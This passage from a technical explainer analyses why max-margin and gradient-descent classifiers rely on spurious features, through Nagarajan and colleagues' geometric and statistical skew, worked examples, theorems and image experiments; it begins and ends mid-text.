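Suppose that both features are noisy copies of the label, with $x_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_{\text{inv}}^2)$ and $x_{\text{sp}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_{\text{sp}}^2)$. The most accurate rule for the training distribution predicts the sign of

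$$\frac{x_{\text{inv}}}{\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2} + \frac{x_{\text{sp}}}{\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2}$$

(The paper's appendix divides by $\sigma$ instead of $\sigma^2$, but this doesn't affect the argument.) If $\sigma_{\text{inv}} = 1$ and $\sigma_{\text{sp}} = 2$, the invariant feature alone gives 84.1% accuracy and the combined rule gives 86.8%. If the spurious correlation then reverses, the combined rule falls to 74.9%, while the invariant feature alone still gives 84.1%. More training data from the same source would not help, because the combined rule is the best one for the training distribution.

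In his slides, Nagarajan describes this account as the basis for Colored MNIST and many later proofs. But as $\sigma_{\text{inv}}$ approaches zero, so does the best rule's relative weight on the spurious feature, so the account can't explain failures in tasks without such noise.

The distinction also affects which remedies seem to work. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) discusses two versions of Colored MNIST. In the original, some labels are deliberately wrong, so the colour carries information about the label that the digit lacks. In the other, the digit determines the label. Arjovsky and colleagues' method did far better than ERM on the original but no better on the other version.

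### Invariant features that move

The second failure occurs without a spurious feature. Suppose the true rule is that an example is positive if $x_{\text{inv}} \ge -0.5$, and that every training example has $x_{\text{inv}} = 2y$ or $3y$. The max-margin classifier puts its boundary at 0, halfway between the classes. If the test examples then have $x_{\text{inv}} = -0.5 + 0.1y$, the positive ones lie at −0.4 and the classifier labels them all negative. The equivalent in photographs would be a test set in which every cow and camel is partly hidden.

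Choosing a different boundary doesn't solve this, because every cut between −2 and 2 fits the training data. Ahuja and colleagues proved a general version for linear classification. If the training values of the invariant features are bounded and leave a gap around the true boundary, and nothing restricts their values in new domains, then any deterministic algorithm will make avoidable errors in some domain. Linear regression is less vulnerable, because its numerical labels can determine a slope that holds beyond the training range. Ahuja and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by assuming only that new domains contain no invariant feature values that were absent from training. Nagarajan and colleagues make the stricter assumption that the invariant features have the same distribution in every domain.

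### A neat relation between the features

Now suppose the positive examples lie on the line $x_{\text{inv}} + x_{\text{sp}} = 1$ and the negative examples on $x_{\text{inv}} + x_{\text{sp}} = -1$. If the spurious feature is always 0.8 or −0.8, the positive examples are at (0.2, 0.8) and (1.8, −0.8), and the negative examples are at (−0.2, −0.8) and (−1.8, 0.8). The sign of $x_{\text{inv}}$ always matches the label. If the four positions are equally common, $x_{\text{sp}}$ alone does not help predict the label.

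The max-margin classifier still gives both features a weight of 1, because the weights (1, 1) have a norm of only 1.41, whereas $x_{\text{inv}}$ alone would need a weight of 5 to give the examples at 0.2 and −0.2 a margin of 1. If the relation breaks at test time, a positive example with $x_{\text{inv}} = 0.2$ can have $x_{\text{sp}} = -0.8$. The classifier then gives it a score of −0.6 and misclassifies it. A feature that is uncorrelated with the label can therefore still cause errors if it helps offset variation in another feature.

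### Many weak cues

A single background cue that agrees with the label 90% of the time is wrong on the other 10% of examples, but many weaker cues combined may be right on every example. Suppose there are $D$ spurious coordinates, each equal to 1 or −1, and coordinate $i$ independently agrees with the label with probability $p_i > \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{c}{2}$ for some constant $c > 0$. The invariant feature is a single coordinate equal to the label.

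Give each spurious coordinate a weight of $1/\sqrt{D}$, so that the weights together have norm 1. The expected margin from these coordinates is then more than $c\sqrt{D}$, while the random variation around it doesn't grow with $D$. For large enough $D$, the spurious coordinates alone therefore give every training example a margin of at least $c\sqrt{D}/2$, with high probability. The invariant coordinate can contribute a margin of only 1 for the same norm. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that the max-margin classifier satisfies

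$$\frac{\lVert w_{\text{sp}} \rVert}{w_{\text{inv}}} \ge \frac{c\sqrt{D}}{2}$$

so its relative reliance on the spurious coordinates grows with their number, even though each is barely better than a coin toss. They treat this as an extreme case of geometric skew, the first of their two mechanisms, with no minority group at all.

They tested the idea on handwritten digits, with 0–4 as one class and 5–9 as the other. Each image had a second channel of random pixels. Each pixel in this channel was set to 0.1 with probability $p$ for one class and $1-p$ for the other, and to 0 otherwise, with $p = 0.55$ in one training domain and $p = 0.60$ in the other. The difference between the classes in this channel is invisible to the eye, but the channel has 784 pixels, so counting those set to 0.1 identifies the class more than 99% of the time, even at $p = 0.55$. At test time $p$ was 0, and the accuracy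 of a small neural network fell to 0.

That test reversed the signal and made it ten times as strong as in the domain with $p = 0.55$. In that domain, an image had about 431 of its 784 pixels on if it was in one class and about 353 if it was in the other. In the test set, every image had either all of its pixels on or none. The drop to zero shows that the network had learned to use the pixels, but it also reflects the size of the shift.

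The setting comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), which also reports that an ordinarily trained classifier put some weight on pixels very weakly correlated with the label. Such correlations can arise by chance in a finite training set.

### Mixed features, and a line in the blue channel

In the last counterexample, the input doesn't give the learner the spurious feature separately. Each input is $(x_{\text{inv}},\, x_{\text{inv}} + x_{\text{sp}})$, where $x_{\text{inv}} = y$ and $x_{\text{sp}}$ is 0.5 or −0.5 regardless of the label. The second coordinate always has the same sign as the label, so it also predicts the label in training. The max-margin weights are 0.8 and 0.4, so the score is $1.2\,x_{\text{inv}} + 0.4\,x_{\text{sp}}$. Switching $x_{\text{sp}}$ between its two training values never causes an error, but if $x_{\text{sp}}$ falls below −3, every positive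 example gets a negative score.

Colour photographs have roughly this structure, because their red, green and blue channels contain nearly the same picture. Nagarajan and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and added a vertical line of constant brightness to the last channel of every image. The line was unrelated to the class. When they made it brighter at test time, as a camera fault might, the accuracy of a ResNet (a standard image-recognition network) fell by at least 27%.

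For the control, the researchers erased the picture from the last channel and left only the line. The input was then close to $(x_{\text{inv}}, x_{\text{sp}})$, and changing the line's brightness no longer affected accuracy. This is good evidence for the explanation, since the line and its changes were the same in both cases. Before it was erased, the picture in that channel was very faint, because they had compressed its contrast to a ninth of the original to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. The network still relied on the channel enough to fail.

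Two variations of the experiment are consistent with this explanation. Random Gaussian changes did not cause the failure, presumably because they didn't line up with the network's learned weights. A network trained on a mixture of vertical and horizontal lines was also more robust than one trained only on vertical lines.

### The same best rule before and after

When the invariant features determine the label, the correct rule is the same in training and in use. Writing $s(x)$ for the invariant features of an input, we have

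$$p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{train}}(y \mid s(x)) = p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$$

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call these "perception tasks" in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, and include Waterbirds and CelebA among them. In such a task, a learner could reach zero loss with a rule that works in every domain. If it ends up with a different rule, the cause is how it chooses among the rules that fit a finite training set.

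Extra training domains don't necessarily narrow that choice. Any linear rule with no intercept and $w_{\text{inv}} > |w_{\text{sp}}|$ classifies all four corners of the square of cows and camels correctly. Ahuja and colleagues observe that even infinitely many training domains with different mixtures of the four corners would not rule out any of these rules.

### How realistic the conditions are

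The requirement that the invariant features determine the label is the easiest to defend. Ahuja and colleagues argue that most human-labelled datasets meet it, since a person labelling a coloured digit looks at the digit and ignores the colour. Blurred objects are a rare exception they mention. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats such tasks as one of the canonical cases and calls them "easy-to-learn". It also assumes that their invariant features are harder to learn than the spurious ones, which is not among the five conditions.

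For linear classifiers, the conditions also imply that a linear rule on the invariant features is enough. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task where no such rule is enough, because the true signal depends on whether two inputs match. The spurious feature in this task is linear.

Nagarajan and colleagues concede that an identical invariant distribution may seem unrealistic, since the mix of cow breeds varies from place to place, but they argue that dropping the condition would only make it easier for ERM to fail. This is a sound reason to study easy tasks, because a failure there can't be due to any of the excluded difficulties. It doesn't establish what causes failures on real photographs, though. The background of a Waterbirds picture is thousands of pixels, so the failure on Waterbirds could involve many weak cues as well as whatever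 causes failure in the easy tasks.

To separate these causes, researchers need data in which they can measure and remove the spurious feature. Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the field lacks natural datasets like this. Researchers can control the spurious features in MNIST-like collections, but those features are synthetic. Collections such as PACS are realistic, but it isn't clear what their spurious features are. Group labels may not solve the problem either, because Nguyen, Nagarajan and Neyshabur (2021) found in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* that the groups in standard benchmarks can miss some spurious correlations.

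Easy tasks also serve as a minimum standard for new training methods. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) includes a cow and camel task close to this class. Its animal features are scaled to a hundredth of the size of the background features, so a rule based on the animal alone needs large weights. With three training domains, Ahuja and colleagues measured a 42% error rate for ERM on this task, and no errors for a model trained on data with shuffled backgrounds.

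### The four-point puzzle

The square of cows and camels meets all five conditions and has a strong spurious correlation, but the max-margin classifier still ignores the background completely. Enlarging the background feature doesn't change this, because the background terms cancel for any value of $B$ when the margin requirements are added. A linear rule that gave the background some weight would still be correct after the swap from grass to sand if it had classified all four corners correctly in training, because the swapped test set contains only those four points. It would fail only if the background took a more extreme value than in training.

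The result was different on a task with real digits. Nagarajan and colleagues again divided MNIST into 0–4 and 5–9, and turned each image into 50,000 random features, enough for a linear classifier to separate the classes. They then added one binary spurious feature that, within each class, did not depend on the digit. As they raised its agreement with the label in training from 50% to 100%, the max-margin classifier became steadily less accurate on test data in which the feature always disagreed with the label.

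This task also meets the five conditions, so they don't account for the difference. But every cow in the four-point dataset has exactly the same shape value, whereas handwritten digits vary, and some lie much closer to the boundary than others. Even meaningless variation can be enough to make a classifier fail. Puli and colleagues started with the same kind of four points, made the background feature ten times as large as the invariant one, and added 298 columns of random noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 such examples, with 90% agreement between background and label, classified all of them correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% when the agreement fell to 10%. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) describes the same pattern in a similar task, where the max-margin classifier relies on the spurious feature when it is large enough and uses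 the noise to fit the exceptions.

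## How a small minority group tilts the max-margin classifier (geometric skew)

A large group of images usually includes some hard cases, such as a sloppily written digit or an animal photographed from an odd angle, while a small group may include none. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that this difference can make the max-margin classifier use a spurious feature, even in a task that meets all five conditions.

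### Fitting more examples takes larger weights

Nagarajan and colleagues begin their argument by measuring how the weight norm of the max-margin classifier changes with the size of the training set. They used the random features from their digits task, left out the spurious feature, and computed the classifier for training sets of 100 to 6,400 images. The norm grew as the training set did, and they found the same growth for two classes of CIFAR-10 and for a small dataset on obesity.

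The max-margin classifier has the smallest norm that meets one requirement per training example, so an extra example can raise the norm or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. In the square of cows and camels, extra copies of the four points leave it unchanged. The norm was therefore not guaranteed to keep rising on real images, but over this range it did. A larger norm puts the boundary closer to the nearest example, so the gap between the classes narrows as the dataset grows.

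Nagarajan and colleagues assume this growth, so their explanation of the failure covers only data that shows it. They suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder images, but they don't prove it.

The evidence for neural networks is less direct, because margin is not as clearly defined for them. The researchers instead measured how far the weights had moved from their starting values by the time the network fitted the training set, a measure earlier papers had used to study why networks do well on in-distribution data. This distance grew with the number of examples for a simple network on digits, and for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 trained with a constant learning rate (the size of the training steps). When they trained the ResNet with Adam and a decaying learning rate, the distance levelled off. They attribute this to the decay, which they say makes the comparison between small and large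 datasets unfair. They may well be right, but decaying the learning rate is ordinary practice, so it is less certain that the premise holds for networks as people usually train them.

### A cheaper rule that uses the background

Suppose the inputs also include a spurious feature that equals $B$ or $-B$. Its sign matches the label's in most training examples (the majority group) and is opposite in the rest (the minority group). Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest weights on the invariant features alone that give every training example a margin of at least 1, and let $w_{\text{min}}$ be the smallest that do so for the minority group. The minority group has far fewer examples, so by the growth just described $\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert$ is much smaller than $\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap geometric skew.

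One way to fit the data is to ignore the spurious feature and use $w_{\text{all}}$. There is also a second way:

1. Give the spurious feature a weight of $1/B$. This adds 1 to the margin of every majority example and subtracts 1 from the margin of every minority example.
2. Use $2w_{\text{min}}$ on the invariant features. This adds at least 2 to the margin of every minority example, which leaves each of them with a margin of at least 1.

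The combined rule has a norm of $\sqrt{4\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert^2 + 1/B^2}$. If that is less than $\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$, the rule that ignores the background can't be the max-margin classifier.

The weights $w_{\text{min}}$ are chosen without regard to the majority examples, so they could push some of them to the wrong side of the decision boundary. The proof therefore uses the smallest weights that give the minority a margin of at least 1 and also keep every majority example on the correct side. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this extra requirement hardly changed the norm of the weights.

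A small example shows the effect in numbers. Suppose the invariant feature is $y$ for hard cases and $4y$ for easy ones. The spurious feature is $2y$ in the majority group and $-2y$ in the minority group. The majority contains both hard and easy cases, but the minority contains only easy ones. Two requirements matter, one for the hard majority cases and one for the easy minority cases:

$$w_{\text{inv}} + 2w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1, \qquad 4w_{\text{inv}} - 2w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1$$

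The smallest weights that meet both are $w_{\text{inv}} = 0.4$ and $w_{\text{sp}} = 0.3$, with a norm of 0.5. The purely invariant rule needs weights of 1 and 0, with a norm of 1. The tilted boundary is therefore twice as far from the nearest training example, and by the max-margin criterion it is the better classifier. These are the scores of both rules on examples with $y = +1$:

| Example | Invariant feature | Spurious feature | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (0.4, 0.3) |
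|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, majority | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Easy, majority | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Easy, minority | 4 | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hard, minority (not in training) | 1 | −2 | 1 | −0.2 |

The tilted classifier fits every training example but gets hard minority cases wrong at test time. If 10% of examples are hard and 10% belong to the minority, hard minority cases make up 1% of ordinary test data, so the classifier is 99% accurate. If the spurious correlation reverses completely, every hard example is in the minority and the classifier gets it wrong, so accuracy falls to 90%.

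Adding one hard minority example per class to the training set creates a new requirement, $w_{\text{inv}} - 2w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1$. Summing this with the requirement for the hard majority cases gives $w_{\text{inv}} \ge 1$, so the weights return to (1, 0).

The size of the spurious feature also matters here, unlike in the square. If the feature were $\pm 0.5$ instead of $\pm 2$, the max-margin weights would be (0.8, 0.4). The classifier would still use the background, but a hard minority example would score 0.6 and be classified correctly.

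This classifier fits exceptions with an invariant feature, but a network can also memorise them. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) argue that spurious correlations are particularly harmful when a network combines them with memorised exceptions.

### When more data helps

The example is consistent with the two features being independent within each class, because that condition applies to the distribution, and a small sample can depart from it by chance. If a sample has 90 majority animals and 10 minority animals, and each animal has a 10% chance of being a hard case, the majority will almost certainly include a hard case, but the chance that the minority includes none is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. With 1,000 animals in the same proportions, that chance falls to $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%.

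More data therefore removes the skew in this example, because no case is harder than those whose invariant feature equals $y$. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) describes the same pattern in a toy model with a true gap between the classes. As the sample grows, the minority group's margin on the invariant feature levels off at its true value of 0.1, and the skew disappears.

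If larger samples keep producing harder cases, the skew can persist at any dataset size. Suppose, for illustration, that the norm needed to fit $n$ examples grew in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. Fitting a minority that made up 1% of the data would then require a tenth of the norm needed to fit the whole dataset, whether there were ten thousand images or ten million. The measurements on digits stop at 6,400 images, which is too few to tell whether the norm eventually levels off.

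New minority examples can help only if some of them are harder to fit than the old ones. Copies of existing examples add no new constraints to the max-margin problem, so its solution stays the same. Upsampling the minority group, which means showing its examples to the learner more often, therefore does not address geometric skew, as Nagarajan and colleagues point out in their slides.

### Bounds on the spurious weight

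Theorem 1 in the paper turns the argument into bounds on the weight that the max-margin classifier gives to the spurious feature. Write $r = \lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert / \lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$ for the ratio of the two norms. For any task that meets the five conditions, with $B = 1$, the informal version of the theorem is

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

The lower bound comes from comparing two norms. The recipe above shows that the max-margin classifier's norm is at most $\sqrt{4\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert^2 + 1}$, leaving aside the small correction for majority examples. The spurious feature can add at most $w_{\text{sp}}$ to any margin. If $w_{\text{sp}}$ is less than 1, the invariant features must supply a margin of at least $1 - w_{\text{sp}}$ on every example, which requires a norm of at least $(1 - w_{\text{sp}})\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$. When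 $\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$ is large and $\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert$ is small, both bounds can hold only if $w_{\text{sp}}$ is large.

The upper bound comes from the minority examples. A positive spurious weight subtracts $w_{\text{sp}}$ from their margins, so the invariant features have to supply at least $1 + w_{\text{sp}}$, which takes a norm of at least $(1 + w_{\text{sp}})\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert$. The max-margin classifier's norm can't exceed $\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$, because the purely invariant rule meets every margin constraint at that norm. Therefore $(1 + w_{\text{sp}})\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert \le \lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$, and dividing by $\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert$ gives $w_{\text{sp}} \le \lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert / \lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert - 1$.

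As the training correlation approaches 1, the minority group shrinks towards nothing, the ratio $r$ approaches 0, and the lower bound pushes $w_{\text{sp}}$ up to about 1. Reversing the sign of the spurious feature takes $2w_{\text{sp}}$ off an example's margin, so an example with a margin of 1 in training drops to about −1. As the correlation approaches 0.5, the groups become equal in size, and $r$ should come close to 1. The upper bound then forces the spurious weight towards 0. At $r = 0.9$, the weight is at most 0.11.

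The theorem refers only to the ratio of norms. The empirical premise includes the claim that a stronger correlation lowers this ratio. The bounds leave a wide range of cases undecided. $r$ must be below 1/4 for the lower bound to be positive, and below 1/16 for it to guarantee that the examples nearest the boundary will fail after a reversal. At $r = 0.5$, the bounds allow any spurious weight from 0 to 1.

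Theorem 3, the full version, allows any value of $B$ and bounds the scaled weight $B\,w_{\text{sp}}$, which is the amount that the spurious feature can add to a score. Its lower bound is

$$B\,w_{\text{sp}} \;\ge\; 1 - 2\sqrt{\tilde r + c^2}, \qquad c = \frac{1}{2B\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}$$

where $\tilde r$ is the same ratio with the slightly larger minority weights from the proof. If the right-hand side is negative, the bound is 0. It applies only if the minority needs less than about half the norm that the majority needs. The term $c$ is large when the spurious feature is weak or when the invariant features are already cheap to use, and in both cases relying on the background saves little. The upper bound is the smaller of $1/r - 1$ and $B\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$.

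Nagarajan and colleagues left these bounds loose to simplify the proof. Their proof gives $\tilde r^2$ under the square root where the theorem has $\tilde r$, and the squared form is tighter because $\tilde r \le 1$. In the worked example, $B = 2$ and $r = \tilde r = 0.25$, and the true value of $B\,w_{\text{sp}}$ is 0.6. The theorem's lower bound is 0, the tighter one is 0.29, and the upper bound is 2. Once the hard minority examples are in the training set, $r = 1$ and the upper bound is 0, which matches the weights of (1, 0).

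The upper bound also implies that the max-margin classifier can't use the spurious feature if fitting the minority takes as large a weight norm as fitting the whole dataset. In these easy tasks, geometric skew is therefore necessary for the max-margin classifier to fail in this way, and sufficient when it is severe enough.

### Digits and coloured lines

Geometric skew explains the digits experiment, which the square could not. A stronger correlation in training means a smaller minority group, so accuracy after the reversal declined steadily as the correlation increased. The spurious feature was only about a tenth of the length of the vector of invariant features. Nagarajan and colleagues found a similar decline with two classes of CIFAR-10. These two experiments are the cleanest tests of the theory, because stopping gradient descent too early can't have caused the decline.

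Nagarajan and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a ResNet. In one experiment, they drew four lines on each CIFAR-10 image: a vertical line in each of the three colour channels, and a horizontal line in the first. Each line had one of two brightness levels, giving sixteen possible patterns, and they assigned a different pattern to each of the ten classes. Half of the training images in each class carried the pattern for that class, and the rest carried one of the other nine at random. They report an accuracy of 84.6% on the training distribution and 72.5% (plus or minus about 7 points) on test data where the pattern was uncorrelated with the class. The object in the picture determined the class in both cases.

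They think the drop occurs because a ResNet's weights have to move further to fit more CIFAR-10 images. But the experiment matches the theorem only loosely. The minority group was not small, since it contained half of the images, although any particular wrong pattern appeared on only about 5.6% of the images in a class. They also trained the network by gradient descent for a limited time, which can favour a spurious feature for reasons unrelated to geometry. The experiment shows that a network can rely on a spurious feature in an easy task, but it doesn't isolate geometric skew as the cause.

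### Cats and dogs in blue and green

In another experiment, a model failed even though colour and label were uncorrelated. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted photographs of cats and dogs by setting the red channel to zero and putting copies of a single-channel picture in the green and blue channels. Bluish photographs had the blue copy at 95% of the original brightness and the green copy at 5%, and greenish photographs had the reverse. The researchers chose the tint at random, so cats and dogs were equally likely to be bluish.

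Only about 20 of the 18,000 training photographs (0.1%) were greenish. When every test photograph was greenish, a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20 points, to around 58%. Guessing would give 50%. The failure was less severe when 10% of the training photographs were greenish.

Tint and species are not linked in this training set, but there is a hidden correlation in the difference between the two channels. Let $I$ be the original single-channel picture. The blue and green channels sum to $I$ in every photograph, so their sum is an invariant feature that identifies the animal. The difference, blue minus green, is $0.9I$ for a bluish photograph and $-0.9I$ for a greenish one. Any set of pixel weights that separates cats from dogs in $I$ will therefore, when applied to the difference, give the correct answer for bluish photographs and the opposite answer for greenish ones. This weighted difference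 is a spurious feature that agrees with the label on 99.9% of the training set, and the greenish photographs are the minority group.

In Colored MNIST, by contrast, colour itself correlates with the label. The difference between the channels is positive at every inked pixel for one colour and negative for the other, so adding up the differences reveals the colour. With the cats and dogs, the difference helps only after the classifier weights the pixels in a way that separates the species. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that the resulting feature is much smaller in magnitude, and that the minority group must therefore be much smaller before the failure appears. This agrees with the role of $B$ in Theorem 3.

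The explanation is informal, and a calculation for a linear classifier suggests that it is incomplete. If we train a linear classifier without an intercept on bluish photographs alone, the smallest weights are 19 times as large on the blue channel as on the green. Turning a bluish photograph into a greenish one then reduces its score to about a tenth but does not change the sign, so the classifier still labels the animal correctly. The ResNet's errors therefore probably also depend on its constant terms or its nonlinear layers.

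A version of the experiment with digits provides better support. During training, each image was brighter in the first of two channels than in the second, by varying amounts. In the test set, the image was entirely in the second channel, and accuracy fell. In a control experiment, both channels held equally bright copies of the image during training. The control network had also never seen an image with a blank first channel, but its accuracy fell much less, so unfamiliarity alone would not explain the result. The difference in brightness between the channels would explain it, because that difference was always zero in the control's training set, and a max-margin classifier gives no weight to a feature that is always zero.

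### Rebalancing the margin

Geometric skew arises because the minority group is too easy to fit, so Nagarajan and colleagues propose making it artificially harder. Let $m_{\text{maj}}(w)$ and $m_{\text{min}}(w)$ be the smallest margins that a classifier with weights $w$ gives to any example in the majority and minority groups. Their balanced max-margin classifier is

$$w_{\text{bal}} = \arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert = 1}\ \min\big(m_{\text{maj}}(w),\; c\,m_{\text{min}}(w)\big)$$

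where $c$ is now a small positive constant that the user chooses. With $c = 0.1$, a minority example needs ten times the margin of a majority example to count as equally safe.

In the worked example, $c = 0.25$ gives exactly the right answer. The requirement for easy minority cases becomes $4w_{\text{inv}} - 2w_{\text{sp}} \ge 4$, and the smallest weights that meet both this and the requirement for hard majority cases are (1, 0). With $c = 0.1$, the weights are instead proportional to (2.2, −0.6), so the classifier relies on the background in the opposite direction. It still classifies all four kinds of example correctly, but the hard majority cases are now the ones close to the boundary. The ideal $c$ here is the ratio $r$, which a user could calculate only by separating the invariant features from the spurious one.

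The method also requires group labels to identify the minority examples whose margins it scales down. Nagarajan and colleagues note that this limits it to settings such as fairness research, where the groups are often known. Even then the labels may be incomplete, as Nguyen and colleagues found for standard benchmarks. The cats and dogs example would also lack labels, since nobody would label photographs by tint after checking that tint and species were uncorrelated.

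Related methods similarly adjust the classifier's raw scores, or logits, during gradient descent, before computing the loss. *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (2022) proposes a loss function of this general type and names geometric skew as one of the two main reasons ERM performs poorly on such data. In their slides, Nagarajan and colleagues warn that logit adjustment can only partly help when there are many features. It may also not help when training stops after a finite time, because the weights can still be far from the max-margin direction.

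## How early gradient steps preserve a spurious correlation (statistical skew)

After any finite amount of training, gradient descent can leave the weights far from the max-margin direction, so a classifier can rely on a spurious feature that the max-margin classifier would ignore. Nagarajan and colleagues showed this by training a linear classifier on 2,048 examples from the square of cows and camels. They varied the proportion $p$ of examples in which the background agreed with the label, and tracked the background's share of the weights, $w_{\text{sp}}/\lVert w\rVert$. In theory this share should fall to zero, but even after long training it seemed to stall at a level that rose with $p$.

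Statistical skew causes a model to keep relying on a spurious correlation during training. Majority examples, where the correlation holds, outnumber minority examples, where it doesn't. The first gradient steps build that imbalance into the weights, and the later steps are too small to correct it quickly.

### Solving the four points exactly

Let both features take the values 1 and −1, and let the loss on an example with margin $m$ be $e^{-m}$. This exponential loss behaves much like the logistic loss and is easier to solve. Each gradient step moves the weights along the average of $y\,x\,e^{-m}$ over the training set. All the weights start at zero, so $e^{-m}$ is initially 1 for every example and the first step follows the plain average of $y\,x$. The shape feature always agrees with the label, so its average is 1. The background agrees with the label in a fraction $p$ of the examples, so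 its average is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. At $p=0.9$, the background weight initially grows 0.8 times as fast as the shape weight.

To follow the rest of the training, we can make the steps so small that the weights change continuously with time $t$, which is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. A majority example has the margin $u=w_{\text{inv}}+w_{\text{sp}}$ and a minority example has $v=w_{\text{inv}}-w_{\text{sp}}$. Gradient descent changes them at the rates

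$$\frac{du}{dt}=2p\,e^{-u},\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=2(1-p)\,e^{-v}$$

Each equation involves only one of the two margins, so we can solve them separately. Starting from zero weights,

$$w_{\text{inv}}+w_{\text{sp}}=\ln(2pt+1),\qquad w_{\text{inv}}-w_{\text{sp}}=\ln(2(1-p)t+1)$$

Half the sum is the shape weight and half the difference is the background weight. Their ratio, $w_{\text{sp}}/w_{\text{inv}}$, falls very slowly:

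| Agreement in training, $p$ | $t=1$ | $t=1{,}000$ | $t=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.083 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.19 |

Nagarajan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001, so reaching $t=1{,}000$ takes a million steps. Reducing the ratio to 0.01 at $p=0.9$ would require a $t$ of about $10^{48}$.

The background weight only rises, approaching $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is about 1.10 at $p=0.9$. At that value, each majority example contributes one-ninth as much to the gradient as each minority example, but there are nine times as many of them, so the two groups' effects on the background weight cancel. The ratio of the background weight to the shape weight falls only because the shape weight keeps growing. Under the exponential loss, the shape weight grows at a rate equal to the loss, which is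 about 0.001 by $t=1{,}000$, so by then it is growing very slowly.

This suggests taking larger steps as the gradients shrink. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves that for linear models with exponential loss, step sizes that offset the shrinking gradients improve the convergence rate from $1/\log t$ to $\log(t)/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ now counts steps. After a million steps, these rates are 0.072 and 0.014, ignoring constant factors.

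A larger fixed learning rate lowers the ratio much less in the four-point example. Multiplying the rate by ten is equivalent to training ten times as long, which lowers the ratio from 0.17 at $t=1{,}000$ to 0.13. However, *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reports that high learning rates made networks more robust to spurious correlations across a range of datasets and optimisers. Its explanation emphasises confident mistakes on minority examples during training, which the smooth four-point solution does not include.

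### When the leftover weight causes errors

Both margins on the four points are positive as soon as training starts, so the leftover background weight causes errors only if the background feature is larger at test time than in training. At $p=0.9$, the feature would have to be about 5.8 times as large to cause errors in a classifier stopped at $t=1{,}000$, and about 12 times as large for one stopped at $t=1{,}000{,}000$.

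Misclassification is more likely when the background feature is larger or the images vary in difficulty. If the background feature were ±2 in training, the first steps would give the shape and background weights in the ratio 1 to 1.6. A cow on sand would then score $1-3.2=-2.2$ in the same units, so a classifier stopped very early would misclassify it. Real images also vary in difficulty, and a background reversal of ordinary size might be enough to push a new image with a weak invariant feature across the boundary.

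### Bounds for any easy task

Theorem 2 in the paper extends the result to every task that meets the five conditions, however many invariant features it has. To exclude geometric skew, the full version requires the invariant features to have the same distribution among the majority and minority examples in the training set. For continuous-time gradient descent on the exponential loss, starting from zero weights, the informal version is

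$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{1+p}{1+\sqrt{p(1-p)}}}{\ln t}\right)\;\le\;\frac{w_{\text{sp}}(t)\,B}{|w_{\text{inv}}(t)\cdot x_{\text{inv}}|}\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t}\right)$$

The middle expression compares what the spurious feature adds to a training example's score with what the invariant features add. It is zero for the max-margin classifier. The symbols $\Omega$ and $O$ denote lower and upper bounds that hold up to constant factors when $t$ is large.

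The spurious correlation affects the numerators of the two bounds in Theorem 2, but not the $1/\ln t$ rate that Soudry and colleagues proved. Both numerators are zero at $p=0.5$. The lower bound's numerator is 0.07 at $p=0.6$ and 0.38 at $p=0.9$, while the upper bound's is 0.41 and 2.20. The lower bound matters more to anyone hoping to remove the problem by training longer, because it rules out faster convergence. However, its numerator never exceeds $\ln 2$, while the upper bound's grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1, so the theorem is imprecise about very strong correlations.

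The balance point from the four-point case applies here too, so the spurious feature never adds more than $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ to a score, for any $B$. By the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, the invariant features eventually add at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+t)$. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the upper bound.

For the lower bound, Nagarajan and colleagues showed that the spurious weight must reach a certain size before the gradients become too small to push it further. The full version is

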